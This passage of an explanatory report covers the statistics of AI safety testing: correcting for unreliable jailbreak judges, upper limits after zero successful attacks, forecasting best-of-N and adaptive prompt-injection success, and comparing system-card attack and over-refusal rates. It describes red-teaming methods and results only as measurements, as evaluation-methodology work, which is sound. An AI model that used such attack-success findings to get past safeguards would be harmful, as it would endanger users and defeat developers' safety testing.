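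A common shortcut multiplies the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends reporting such a corrected rate, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that the attack with the highest reported rate in one comparison had the lowest after the correction. But precision depends on how common successes are. The judge in the worked example would have a precision of 97% on a calibration set that was half successes, but its estimated precision on the actual trials is about 50%. Multiplying by 97% would lower the 6% only to 5.8%. The shortcut also ignores successes the judge misses, which can matter more. On 596 human-labelled answers, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* found that three language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the real successes.

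A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may also be wrong for another model's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a judge's quality as its sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. The correction divides by this number, so a small mismatch in the calibration can cause a large error in the result. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model's answers before sharing a calibration set between models.

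Even with a good judge, the corrected estimate can be wrong if the judge's error rates are different on the new model's answers. If the false-alarm rate in the worked example were really 5% on those answers, the corrected estimate would be 1.2% instead of 3.4%. No calculation based on the old calibration set could detect this difference.

### Why physicists quote a second error

A systematic error stays the same however often the experiment is repeated. In *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About* (2025), Andrey Seryakov, a former CERN particle physicist, argues that AI papers mostly leave such errors out. Seryakov compares the problem to measuring a cube with a ruler. Repeated measurements reveal the random error, but not that the ruler is wrong. While teaching experimental physics, Seryakov once bought two rulers whose centimetres had different lengths.

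Seryakov's example is an experiment that tested whether an opponent's name changes how a language model bets in poker. With one male and one female name, the model appeared sexist. With ten names, the differences depended on the individual name. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are, then changed which names it treated differently. Each name had 400 runs, so small samples were not the main problem.

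Seryakov advises researchers to vary factors they believe should not matter, such as the wording of a prompt. If the result changes, they can add the change as a separate uncertainty or limit their claim to the settings they tested. Seryakov calls this "an art". It has no general formula, so a range obtained by trying three prompts has no known coverage, unlike a confidence interval.

Physicists often report statistical and systematic errors separately. Barlow and colleagues cite a measurement from the Belle II experiment, which found that a certain particle decays in a particular way 23.2 times per million decays, with a statistical error of +2.2 and −2.1 and a systematic error of ±2.7. Readers can then see what more data would achieve. Ten times as many events would cut the statistical error by a factor of about three, but might leave the systematic error unchanged. Reporting the errors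 separately also helps anyone who combines results, because two experiments that rely on the same calibration share its error, which averaging won't remove.

The tester can split the uncertainty in the worked example in the same way. At the 68% level, the profile-likelihood interval runs from 0.1% to 6.9%. Treating the judge's error rates as exact narrows it to 1.1% to 6.5%. If the squares of the two errors add, the tester could report 3.4%, with a statistical error of +3.1 and −2.4 points and a judge error of +1.6 and −2.3 points. Readers would then know that running more attacks without labelling more answers could remove only part of the uncertainty.

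Cousins treats systematic uncertainties as typical nuisance parameters, each with its own side measurement. This works for a judge's false-alarm rate if humans have labelled a suitable sample, but not for the definition of success, because no side measurement can determine what should count as one.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge can matter. They put 50 harmful requests to the model Llama 2 without any attack, collected 100 answers to each, and counted a request as a success if the judge found at least one successful answer. A judge that looked only for the absence of standard refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%. A trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model following written criteria gave 50%. The 95% Wilson intervals for the highest and lowest results are 92.9% to 100% and 36.6% to 63.4%. They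 don't overlap, and neither accounts for the difference between judges. In a separate test, one attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to the refusal-phrase judge and 4 of 150 according to the language model.

The three judges differ in what they measure, not only in how many mistakes they make. The first measures whether the model avoided a refusal, and the third whether the answer was specific and convincing. Nguyen and colleagues note that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. One author's informal reading gave about 42%, but there were no independent human labels for calculating error rates. Until such labels exist, the most informative report would give each judge's rate with its own sampling interval.

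A judge's errors also add up when a request counts as a success if any one of its answers is flagged. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 failed answers 39.5% of the time. A tester who calibrates the judge on single answers would find only the 1% rate, so a test that allows 50 attempts per request has to be calibrated on whole sets of 50.

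## What can be concluded from zero successes?

When all n attacks fail, the observed success rate is 0%, and the useful number is the highest true rate consistent with that result. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the true rate at which the chance of n failures in a row is 5%, and at any higher rate that chance is smaller.

If the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

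p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper limit is 13.9% for 0 successes in 20 trials and 2.3% for the 129 browser environments in which no attack got past the safeguards of Claude Opus 5.

### The rule of three

Taking logarithms turns the condition into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n. This shortcut, the rule of three, gives 15% for 0 of 20 and 2.3% for 0 of 129. It is always slightly too high, by half a percentage point at 30 trials and by less as n grows.

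The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read about or have had a complication rate of zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that regulators require it when a particular side effect has not occurred in a trial. The review also warns that the rule can give an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has, because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate. The 15% for 0 of 20 reflects how few attempts the tester made, and a model that resists every attack would get the same figure.

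Replacing 0.05 in the formula gives limits at other confidence levels. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this option for small early trials. For 0 successes in 20 trials, the limit is 10.9% at the 90% level and 20.6% at the 99% level.

A zero also depends on how well the tester looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any zero result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. In an AI evaluation, a judge that misses successes makes zeros more common. If the judge never raises false alarms, the tester can correct for the misses by dividing the upper limit by the judge's sensitivity, the share of real successes it catches. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* measured sensitivities of 65% and 6% for language models used as judges. For 0 of 129, a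 sensitivity of 65% raises the limit from 2.3% to 3.5%, and a sensitivity of 6% raises it to 38%. The browser test avoided most of this problem by checking each attack with a program.

### One-sided or two-sided?

A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know how high the attack success rate could be. A one-sided upper limit bounds that rate, with a 5% chance of understating it. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows only a 2.5% chance of understating it, so after zero successes its upper end is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. For 0 of 129, the two-sided upper end is 2.8%. To get the upper end below 1%, a tester needs 368 failed attacks in a row with the two-sided interval and 299 with the one-sided limit. But the one-sided limit can't support a claim that an attack works at least some of the time.

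Testers can call either number a "95%" bound, so a report has to say which one it gives. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a study of a hospital device, calculates its bounds as 3/n, the one-sided limit, but mislabels them as two-sided. The report should also say that the tester chose the one-sided limit before seeing the data, since switching to it after seeing zero successes makes the error rate higher than stated.

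### How many trials does a threshold need?

The same formula can set the sample size in advance. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients and noted that if none of them had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. For an AI evaluation, the table shows how many independent trials bring the one-sided 95% limit below a chosen threshold.

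| Successes observed | Limit below 5% | Limit below 1% | Limit below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

A test with 20 trials can't show that a rate is below 10%, and a test with 129 can't show that it is below 1%, however safe the model is. Each tenfold reduction in the threshold takes about ten times as many trials.

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose a tester plans 299 trials, sees one success and then extends the test to 473. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% can now pass with either no successes in 299 trials or one in 473, so its chance of passing rises from 5.0% to 7.6%.

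### Testing a release threshold

Suppose a developer will release a model only if its attack success rate is below 1%. The easy rule compares the observed rate with this threshold. The stricter rule requires the upper confidence limit to be below 1%. The table compares the two rules using exact binomial probabilities.

| True rate | Chance of passing: observed rate below 1%, 299 trials | Upper limit below 1%, 299 trials | Upper limit below 1%, 1,000 trials |
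|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 74% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 81% | 22% | 44% |
| 1% | 42% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 6.1% | 0.2% | <0.1% |

If a model passes whenever its observed success rate is below 1%, it can succeed at most twice in 299 trials. A model whose true success rate is exactly 1% then passes 42% of the time. Under the stricter rule, which allows no successes, it passes 5% of the time.

The stricter rule also fails many models that are safe enough. With the 299 trials in the earlier table, a model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, fails 26% of the time, and a model at 0.5% fails 78% of the time. Running 1,000 trials reduces these failure rates to 0.4% and 56%, because the limit then stays below 1% with up to four successes. The 299 trials are therefore a bare minimum, suitable only if the developer expects a rate far below the threshold or can accept a false alarm.

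### From one attempt to a hundred

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the formula with a success rate of 1% per attempt, which gives about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts. The upper limit for 0 of 129 is 2.3%, so that result is compatible with a 90% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. Anthropic counted ten attempts at one browser environment as one try.

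The 90% figure is a worst case and a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that an upper 95% bound, chosen to be conservative, may backfire when used in further calculations, and recommends using the whole posterior distribution instead. After 0 successes in 129 trials, averaging over the posterior gives a 43% chance of at least one success in 100 further trials with a uniform prior, and 25% with the Jeffreys prior.

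All three figures assume independent tries. Results from the Opus 5 system card can be used to test that assumption. Anthropic used a set of 1,130 prompt injections from a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan and reported the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1 attempt and within 15. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark for up to 100 attempts. The last three rows of the table come from Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5, with thinking on and no safeguards, and count the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

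| Test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |
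| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% (11 of 129) |

The formula gives too high a result in every row. Rounding doesn't explain the gap for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan test, because the formula would give 2.2% even for a rate of 0.15%. The reason is clearest in the computer-use test, where about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, so extra attempts at the other 13 scenarios produced no successes.

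Some targets are usually much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, so later attempts are made on the harder ones. If targets differ only in this way, the formula with the average rate gives a cautious upper bound. It is accurate for an attacker who moves to a new, randomly chosen target after each attempt.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Applying the formula to each request's own observed rate and averaging the results makes the opposite error. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a rate of zero, so the formula predicts that no number of further attempts will break it.

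*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fitting the beta-binomial model to all the requests together. In this model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large, where α is the first parameter of the beta distribution. This is much slower than the exponential decline in the independence formula. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% will still be unbroken after 1,000.

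Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would be broken within 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the separate formula. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the true share was 92.6%. The beta model predicted 89.4%, and the separate formula predicted 77.2%.

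That accuracy doesn't extend to a result of zero. In these tests, attacks eventually succeeded on between 72% and 100% of requests, so there were many successes to fit the distribution to. If every attempt fails, the best-fitting beta distribution gives every request a success rate of zero, and the forecast is 0% for any number of attempts.

A tester needs more than yes-or-no outcomes to learn something from failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) mostly measured the probability that a model would give one specific harmful answer to each request. They could calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the model never gave that answer. If 100 requests all fail, these probabilities still differ, and the largest ones indicate how high the probability might be for the worst request in a bigger set. The method converts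 each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, so Jones and colleagues fit a line to the top ten scores and extend it.

Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 requests, made from only 900 requests, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the misuse tests of this kind, which started from 100 to 1,000 requests, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. That accuracy is useful for spotting a risk that a small test would miss, but it is too coarse for a release threshold. If a forecast of 0.5% is accurate to within a factor of ten, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%.

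Another approach makes the rare event more common, then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) samples answers from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers. With 500 samples, the method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. To reach rates that low, the rule of three would need about 30,000 answers in a row with none harmful. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers often can't use it.

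Angell and colleagues also show that testing one answer per request can greatly understate how many requests a model will answer harmfully. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any attack. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered once, always choosing the most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

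These estimation methods can also return zero when they find no examples of the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested several on small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods often returned zero for this reason, while another tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that one that errs upwards may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risks.

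### Attacks that the test did not sample

An upper limit on the success rate applies only to attacks like those in the test. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an AI assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed. By the rule of three, the upper limit is 0.05%, or 0.15% if each of the roughly 2,000 participants counts as one trial. Willison was surprised by the result but still wrote that it gives "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker. This is compatible with the limit, which applies to further emails from a similar crowd.

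An upper limit calculated for one combination of attack settings may not hold for another. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one family of attacks with 36 combinations of settings on the same 100 harmful requests. Against Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 combinations had no successes. A tester who had tried only one of those would have reported 0 of 100 and an upper limit of 3.0%. Yet the best combination succeeded on 17% of the requests, and for 43% of them, at least one combination succeeded. Against Mistral-7B, the best combination succeeded on 81% of the requests, and the 36 combinations together succeeded on all of them.

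Maple and colleagues therefore want papers to report "union coverage", the share of requests broken by at least one tested setting, and a measure of how far the best setting exceeds the average one. The second measure, (best − mean)/best, was 0.80 for Mistral-7B because the average setting succeeded only 16% of the time. Union coverage reflects both the variety of settings and the number of attempts, since 36 settings give an attacker 36 attempts at each request. Running the best setting 36 times would show how much of the rise from 17% to 43% comes from repetition alone. In either case, the limit of 3.0%, though correct for the setting tested, was badly misleading about the attack family.

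An adaptive attacker chooses each attempt after seeing how the last one failed, so the success rate can rise from one attempt to the next. There is then no single p to bound, and the independence formula's estimate may be too low instead of too high. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so its browser test used attackers who refined their attacks in response to the model's behaviour. Anthropic considers these conditions more generous than real attackers usually get, because real attackers don't know the target system in advance and risk detection if they keep trying.

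A tester can still get a valid limit for adaptive attackers by counting a whole campaign as one trial, such as one skilled team spending a week trying to break the model. Campaigns by separate teams can be independent even though the attempts within each are not. But campaigns are expensive, so n is small. If ten teams all fail, the upper limit on the next team's chance of success is 26%, provided that team is no more skilled and has no more time than the first ten.

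## How should two small-sample rates be compared or combined?

Suppose a tester tries an attack 20 times, independently, on each of two models. The attack never works on model A and works four times on model B, so the observed rates are 0% and 20%. To judge whether B is really easier to attack, the tester needs an interval for the difference between the two true rates. The usual formula for that interval has the same weakness as the Wald interval for a single rate.

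### No successes against four

To get the standard error of a difference, the Wald method adds the squares of the two rates' standard errors and takes the square root. Model A's estimated standard error is zero, so the standard error of the difference equals model B's, 8.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 37.5 points and excludes zero. Testers usually read that as a significant difference, but the calculation treats A's rate as known to be exactly 0%.

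A better interval combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates, an approach that Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, describes and extends. If d is the observed difference, B minus A, and each rate's Wilson interval has a lower and an upper arm, the ends are

lower end = d − √((B's lower arm)² + (A's upper arm)²)

upper end = d + √((B's upper arm)² + (A's lower arm)²)

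The lower end uses B's lower arm and A's upper arm because the gap shrinks if B's true rate is lower than observed or A's is higher. The Wilson intervals are 0% to 16.1% for A and 8.1% to 41.6% for B. A's upper arm is therefore 16.1 points and B's lower arm is 11.9 points. These combine to 20.05 points, so the interval for the gap runs from −0.05 to 41.6 points and just includes zero.

Fisher's exact test treats the total of four successes as fixed. If the two models were equally vulnerable, any four of the 40 attempts would be equally likely to be the successes. The chance that all four are among B's 20 attempts is (20 × 19 × 18 × 17)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or 5.3%. Including the equally extreme case in which all four are among A's attempts gives p = 0.11.

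Bowyer and colleagues note that standard libraries lack Newcombe's interval, but it takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
from math import hypot
from scipy.stats import binomtest, fisher_exact

def newcombe(kA, nA, kB, nB):
    a = binomtest(kA, nA).proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson")
    b = binomtest(kB, nB).proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson")
    pA, pB = kA / nA, kB / nB
    return (pB - pA - hypot(pB - b.low, a.high - pA),
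            pB - pA + hypot(b.high - pB, pA - a.low))

print(newcombe(0, 20, 4, 20))                   # -0.0005 to 0.416
print(fisher_exact([[0, 20], [4, 16]]).pvalue)  # 0.106
```

For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing random values from each model's posterior and subtracting them. With uniform priors, the probability that B's true rate is higher than A's is 97.6%, so the equal-tailed 95% interval for the difference just excludes zero. The margin is small enough that, with the 2,000 draws in their example code, the interval would include zero in about a third of runs.

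The methods disagree because the evidence is borderline. With one more success against B, both Newcombe's interval (3.8 to 46.9 points) and Fisher's test (p = 0.047) would indicate a difference. The next table shows how often each method would wrongly report a difference between two models with the same true rate, given 20 attempts on each.

| True rate of both models | Wald | Newcombe | Fisher |
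|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

The Wald interval does tolerably here, but much worse at estimating the size of a difference. If the true rates are 1% and 10%, it contains the true 9-point difference in 87% of evaluations, compared with 99.6% for Newcombe's interval. Fisher's test never exceeds its nominal error rate, but with small samples it misses many real differences.

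The choice of interval method matters less with more data. *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, a guide for statisticians that advises against the Wald interval, compares 36 responses among 154 patients with 12 among 77. Eleven methods give intervals for the difference in response rates with lower ends between −4.4 and −2.7 percentage points and upper ends between 17.5 and 19.3.

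### Overlapping bars

Many readers skip these calculations and just check whether the two error bars overlap. For 0 of 20 and 5 of 20, the Wilson bars run from 0% to 16.1% and from 11.2% to 46.9%. They overlap by about five percentage points, even though Newcombe's interval and Fisher's test both indicate a difference. The bars don't separate until the second rate reaches 7 of 20, when Fisher's p-value is already 0.008.

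Requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is too strict a test for a difference between rates. It adds the two arms in full, although both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions at once. If both estimates have the same standard error s, their intervals separate when the gap between the estimates exceeds 3.92s, but a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero when the gap exceeds 2.77s (1.96 × √2 × s). If the true rates are equal, the intervals separate only about 0.6% of the time, compared with 5% for the test based on the difference.

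With 68% bars, as used in physics, checking whether the bars overlap is too lenient a test, because equal rates produce separate bars 16% of the time. The check is also unreliable with Wald bars when one count is zero, because that bar has no width. If Model A scores 0 of 20 and the other model scores 4 of 20, the bars don't touch, although the evidence for a difference is weak.

### The same prompts for both models

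If the tester used the same 20 prompts on both models, the outcomes come in pairs. A prompt that works on both models, or on neither, doesn't help show which model is weaker. McNemar's test therefore uses only the prompts that work on exactly one model. If the models are equally vulnerable, each of these prompts is equally likely to have worked on either one.

In the example, all four such prompts work on B. Four tosses all land on the same side with probability 1/8, so p = 0.125. Pairing gives no extra precision here, and Newcombe's interval for paired data is the same as the unpaired one whenever either model has no successes.

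When both models have some successes, the same two success rates can be clear or weak evidence of a difference, depending on how many prompts work on both. Suppose 4 of 20 prompts work on A and 10 of 20 on B. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives p = 0.10. If the four prompts that work on A all work on B too, six prompts work only on B and none only on A, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.03. If no prompt works on both, ten work only on B and four only on A, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.18.

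Newcombe accounts for pairing by replacing a² + b² under each square root with a² − 2φab + b², where a and b are the two arms and φ is the correlation between the models' outcomes. A small correction lowers positive values of φ. When the four prompts that work on A also work on B, the interval narrows from 0.5–53.4 points to 6.7–49.1 points.

Newcombe tested ten methods on 9,100 combinations of true rates and sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs. The corrected interval contained the true difference 97% of the time on average and 90% in the worst case. The Wald interval for paired data averaged 85%, and in the worst case it almost never contained the true difference. The profile-likelihood interval averaged 95% and fell to 85% in the worst case.

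### Adding asymmetric errors

Physicists distinguish two ways of combining uncertain numbers. The first is to add or average different quantities, such as the success rates of nine kinds of attack, and find the uncertainty of the result. The second is to merge several measurements of the same quantity into one better estimate.

The rule for combining symmetric errors on a sum is to add their squares and take the square root, which physicists call adding in quadrature. When errors are asymmetric, physicists commonly do this separately for the upper and lower errors. Barlow argued in 2004 that this procedure "has no basis".

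*Asymmetric Uncertainties* (Barlow, 2025), a talk at a statistics school, gives a short proof that upper and lower errors should not be added separately in quadrature. Suppose N independent quantities each have errors of +2 and −3. Separate addition gives their sum errors of +2√N and −3√N, which are equally lopsided however large N is. But by the central limit theorem, the distribution of the sum approaches a symmetric bell curve as N grows. Separate addition leaves out the cases in which one quantity is too high and another is too low, so their errors partly cancel.

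A report that averages success rates over categories could make this mistake. Suppose each of nine categories has 1 success in 20 attempts, with 68% likelihood errors of +6.4 and −3.5 points. Adding the upper and lower errors separately in quadrature gives the average errors of +2.1 and −1.2. The profile likelihood for the average gives +1.8 and −1.5, so separate addition puts both ends of the interval too high.

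Newcombe's interval also adds arms in quadrature, so Barlow's objection applies to it in principle, but the error is small with two terms. Barlow and colleagues combine background counts of 4 and 5 events, for which the correct errors on the total are +3.34 and −2.68. Adding the upper and lower errors separately in quadrature gives +3.49 and −2.55. Splitting the same total into nine counts of 1 event each gives +4.07 and −2.10. Newcombe's method is therefore a good approximation for comparing two models, but not for a long sum.

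### Rebuilding a likelihood from three numbers

To merge measurements of the same quantity, physicists add the log-likelihood curves, find the peak of the total and read off where it has dropped by 1/2. Published results often give only an estimate and two errors. Barlow (2004), in *Asymmetric Statistical Errors*, therefore rebuilds an approximate curve from those three numbers. The curve has to peak at the estimate and drop by 1/2 at the end of each error bar. One of the two shapes that worked best is a parabola whose width changes steadily:

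ln L(a) = −½ × [(a − â)/(σ + σ′(a − â))]²

Here â is the estimate, σ₊ and σ₋ are its upper and lower errors, σ = 2σ₊σ₋/(σ₊ + σ₋), and σ′ = (σ₊ − σ₋)/(σ₊ + σ₋). In the other shape, the square of the width changes linearly, rather than the width itself.

Barlow's example combines three results: 1.9 with errors of +0.7 and −0.5, 2.4 with errors of +0.6 and −0.8, and 3.1 with errors of +0.5 and −0.4. The summed curve peaks at 2.76 (+0.29, −0.27). At that peak, the squared terms in brackets are 1.40, 0.32 and 0.71. Their total of 2.42 measures how badly the results disagree. Three compatible measurements would produce a total at least that large about 30% of the time, so combining these results is reasonable. The other shape gives 2.75 (+0.29, −0.26).

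The method is accurate when the results agree, but can be less accurate when they disagree. Barlow and colleagues split six simulated particle lifetimes into two experiments and combined summaries like those a paper would publish. The rebuilt curves gave 1.132, with errors of +0.621 and −0.360, almost the same as the result from all six lifetimes together. Separate addition gave errors of +0.726 and −0.333. For counts of 9 and 1 from two equal periods, the exact average is 5, but the shape in the formula gives 7.35 and the other shape gives 5.20. Barlow and colleagues advise using at least two shapes as a check.

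A result of zero successes shows why the check is needed. For 0 of 20, the 68% errors are +2.5 and −0 points. Putting them into the formula gives a log-likelihood of −½ at every rate above zero, so the curve gives no information about which of those rates are more likely. The other shape gives a nearly straight line that closely matches the true curve, 20 ln(1 − p).

These formulas apply to errors that describe a likelihood, that is, how well different true values fit the data. For errors that describe a distribution, such as the spread of results when a tester varies the wording of a prompt, Barlow and colleagues instead add the means, variances and skews, which also shifts the central value. Combining two results that each have errors of +2 and −1 gives about +2.5 and −1.5 if the errors describe likelihoods, and about +2.6 and −1.7 if they describe distributions. Confusing the two kinds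 of error does less harm than adding the upper and lower errors separately, which gives +2.8 and −1.4.

### Publishing the counts

Barlow and colleagues conclude that when upper and lower errors differ substantially, physicists should ideally publish the full likelihood. For a simple success rate, the counts k and n determine this likelihood, so there is no need to reconstruct it.

A reader who has the counts can compute any type of interval at any confidence level, test the difference from another model, or add a new result. If two laboratories measure the same rate independently, adding their log-likelihoods is the same as adding their counts, so results of 1 of 20 and 3 of 40 combine exactly to 4 of 60, with a Wilson interval from 2.6% to 15.9%.

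A percentage is a poor substitute for the number of successes, even with the sample size. Anthropic's rate of 3.70% for browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 without safeguards doesn't match any whole number of successes in 1,290 attempts, because 47 would be 3.64% and 48 would be 3.72%. If a report gives only estimates and intervals, a reader can still compare two models approximately with the R function *confIntSquareAdd*, which applies Newcombe's square-root formula to any two estimates and their limits.

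Two totals are not always enough. A paired comparison of two models needs the number of prompts that worked on both, on only the first, on only the second, and on neither. If the tester tried each prompt several times, readers also need the number of prompts.

### When pooling is wrong

Adding the counts from two sets of trials assumes that both sets share one success rate. Barlow calls a compatibility check vital before combining measurements of the same quantity, but with few trials the check can miss a real difference. If the true rates are 5% and 20%, Fisher's test with 20 attempts in each set detects the difference only 17% of the time. A tester should therefore also check whether the two sets used the same model version, kind of attack and judge.

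Pooling different categories can even create a difference between identical models. Suppose one kind of attack works half the time on both models and another works 5% of the time on both:

| | Easy attack | Hard attack | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 14 of 100 |
| Model B | 40 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 41 of 100 |

B looks three times as vulnerable in the pooled rates only because the tester ran more easy attacks on it. If a report needs a single number for each model, the tester can average the category rates, using the same weights for every model. Weighting the categories equally gives 27.5% for both models. A reader can do this calculation, or choose weights that better match real attacks, only if the report gives the counts for each category.

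## What do AI evaluation reports print today, and what are they asked to print?

Readers can compute an interval from the counts, so a report with counts and no error bars can be more useful than one with error bars and no counts. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives some safety rates with symmetric error bars, some with counts but no bars, and some as bare percentages.

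### Bars that pass 100%, and 100% without a bar

Anthropic reports in the card that Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.67% (± 0.66%) of 300 harmful requests about elections, so the error bar reaches 100.33%. In a test of 300 acceptable requests, Claude Opus 5 refused 0.33% (± 0.66%) on Anthropic's consumer website, so the error bar starts below zero.

The captions give neither a confidence level nor a method, but a reader can infer both from the numbers. A rate of 99.67% on 300 requests means one failure, which gives a standard error of 0.333 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.97, the 95% multiplier from the t-distribution for a sample of this size, gives 0.66. For two failures, the same calculation gives 0.93, which matches the ± 0.93% that Anthropic prints beside a rate of 0.67%. These are almost certainly 95% Wald intervals with a multiplier slightly larger than the usual 1.96.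 The Wilson interval for 299 successes in 300 requests is 98.1% to 99.9%, so it allows a failure rate of up to 1.9%, about twice the maximum in the printed interval.

The older Mythos 5 had no failures on the harmful requests, and Anthropic prints its result as 100% with no error bar. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 300 successes in 300 trials is 98.8% to 100%.

The same problem is worse in smaller tests. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm on the consumer website, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 94% (± 7%) of the time and its predecessor, Fable 5, 100% of the time. Anthropic doesn't print the number of conversations beside these rates, but the rates and bars fit 50 per model, which would make the results 47 of 50 and 50 of 50. The Wilson intervals would then be 83.8% to 97.9% and 92.9% to 100%. Fisher's test would give p = 0.24, so the evidence that Fable 5 did better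 is weak.

The number of responses is harder to work out from the error bars on the overall rate of harmless responses, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic reports 94.67% (± 0.73%) for Fable 5.1 and 96.94% (± 0.21%) for Fable 5. If both are plain Wald bars, they correspond to about 3,600 and 26,000 independent responses. Without the counts, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic ran fewer tests on Fable 5.1 or calculated its error bar differently.

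### Attack rates with counts but no bars

Anthropic's prompt-injection tables in this card report attack success rates without intervals. They list the number of scenarios, the number of attempts at each, the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, so a reader can calculate the intervals. The table in this report adds them for Fable 5.1.

| Test | Successful attempts | 95% Wilson interval | Scenarios with a success | 95% Wilson interval |
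|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no extra safeguards | 9.26% of 8,000 | 8.6% to 9.9% | 31 of 40 | 62.5% to 87.7% |
| Computer use, no extra safeguards | 2 of 2,800 | 0.02% to 0.26% | 2 of 14 | 4.0% to 39.9% |
| Browser, no extra safeguards | 29 of 1,100 | 1.8% to 3.8% | 10 of 110 | 5.0% to 15.9% |
| Browser, auto mode | 0 of 1,100 | 0% to 0.3% | 0 of 110 | 0% to 3.4% |

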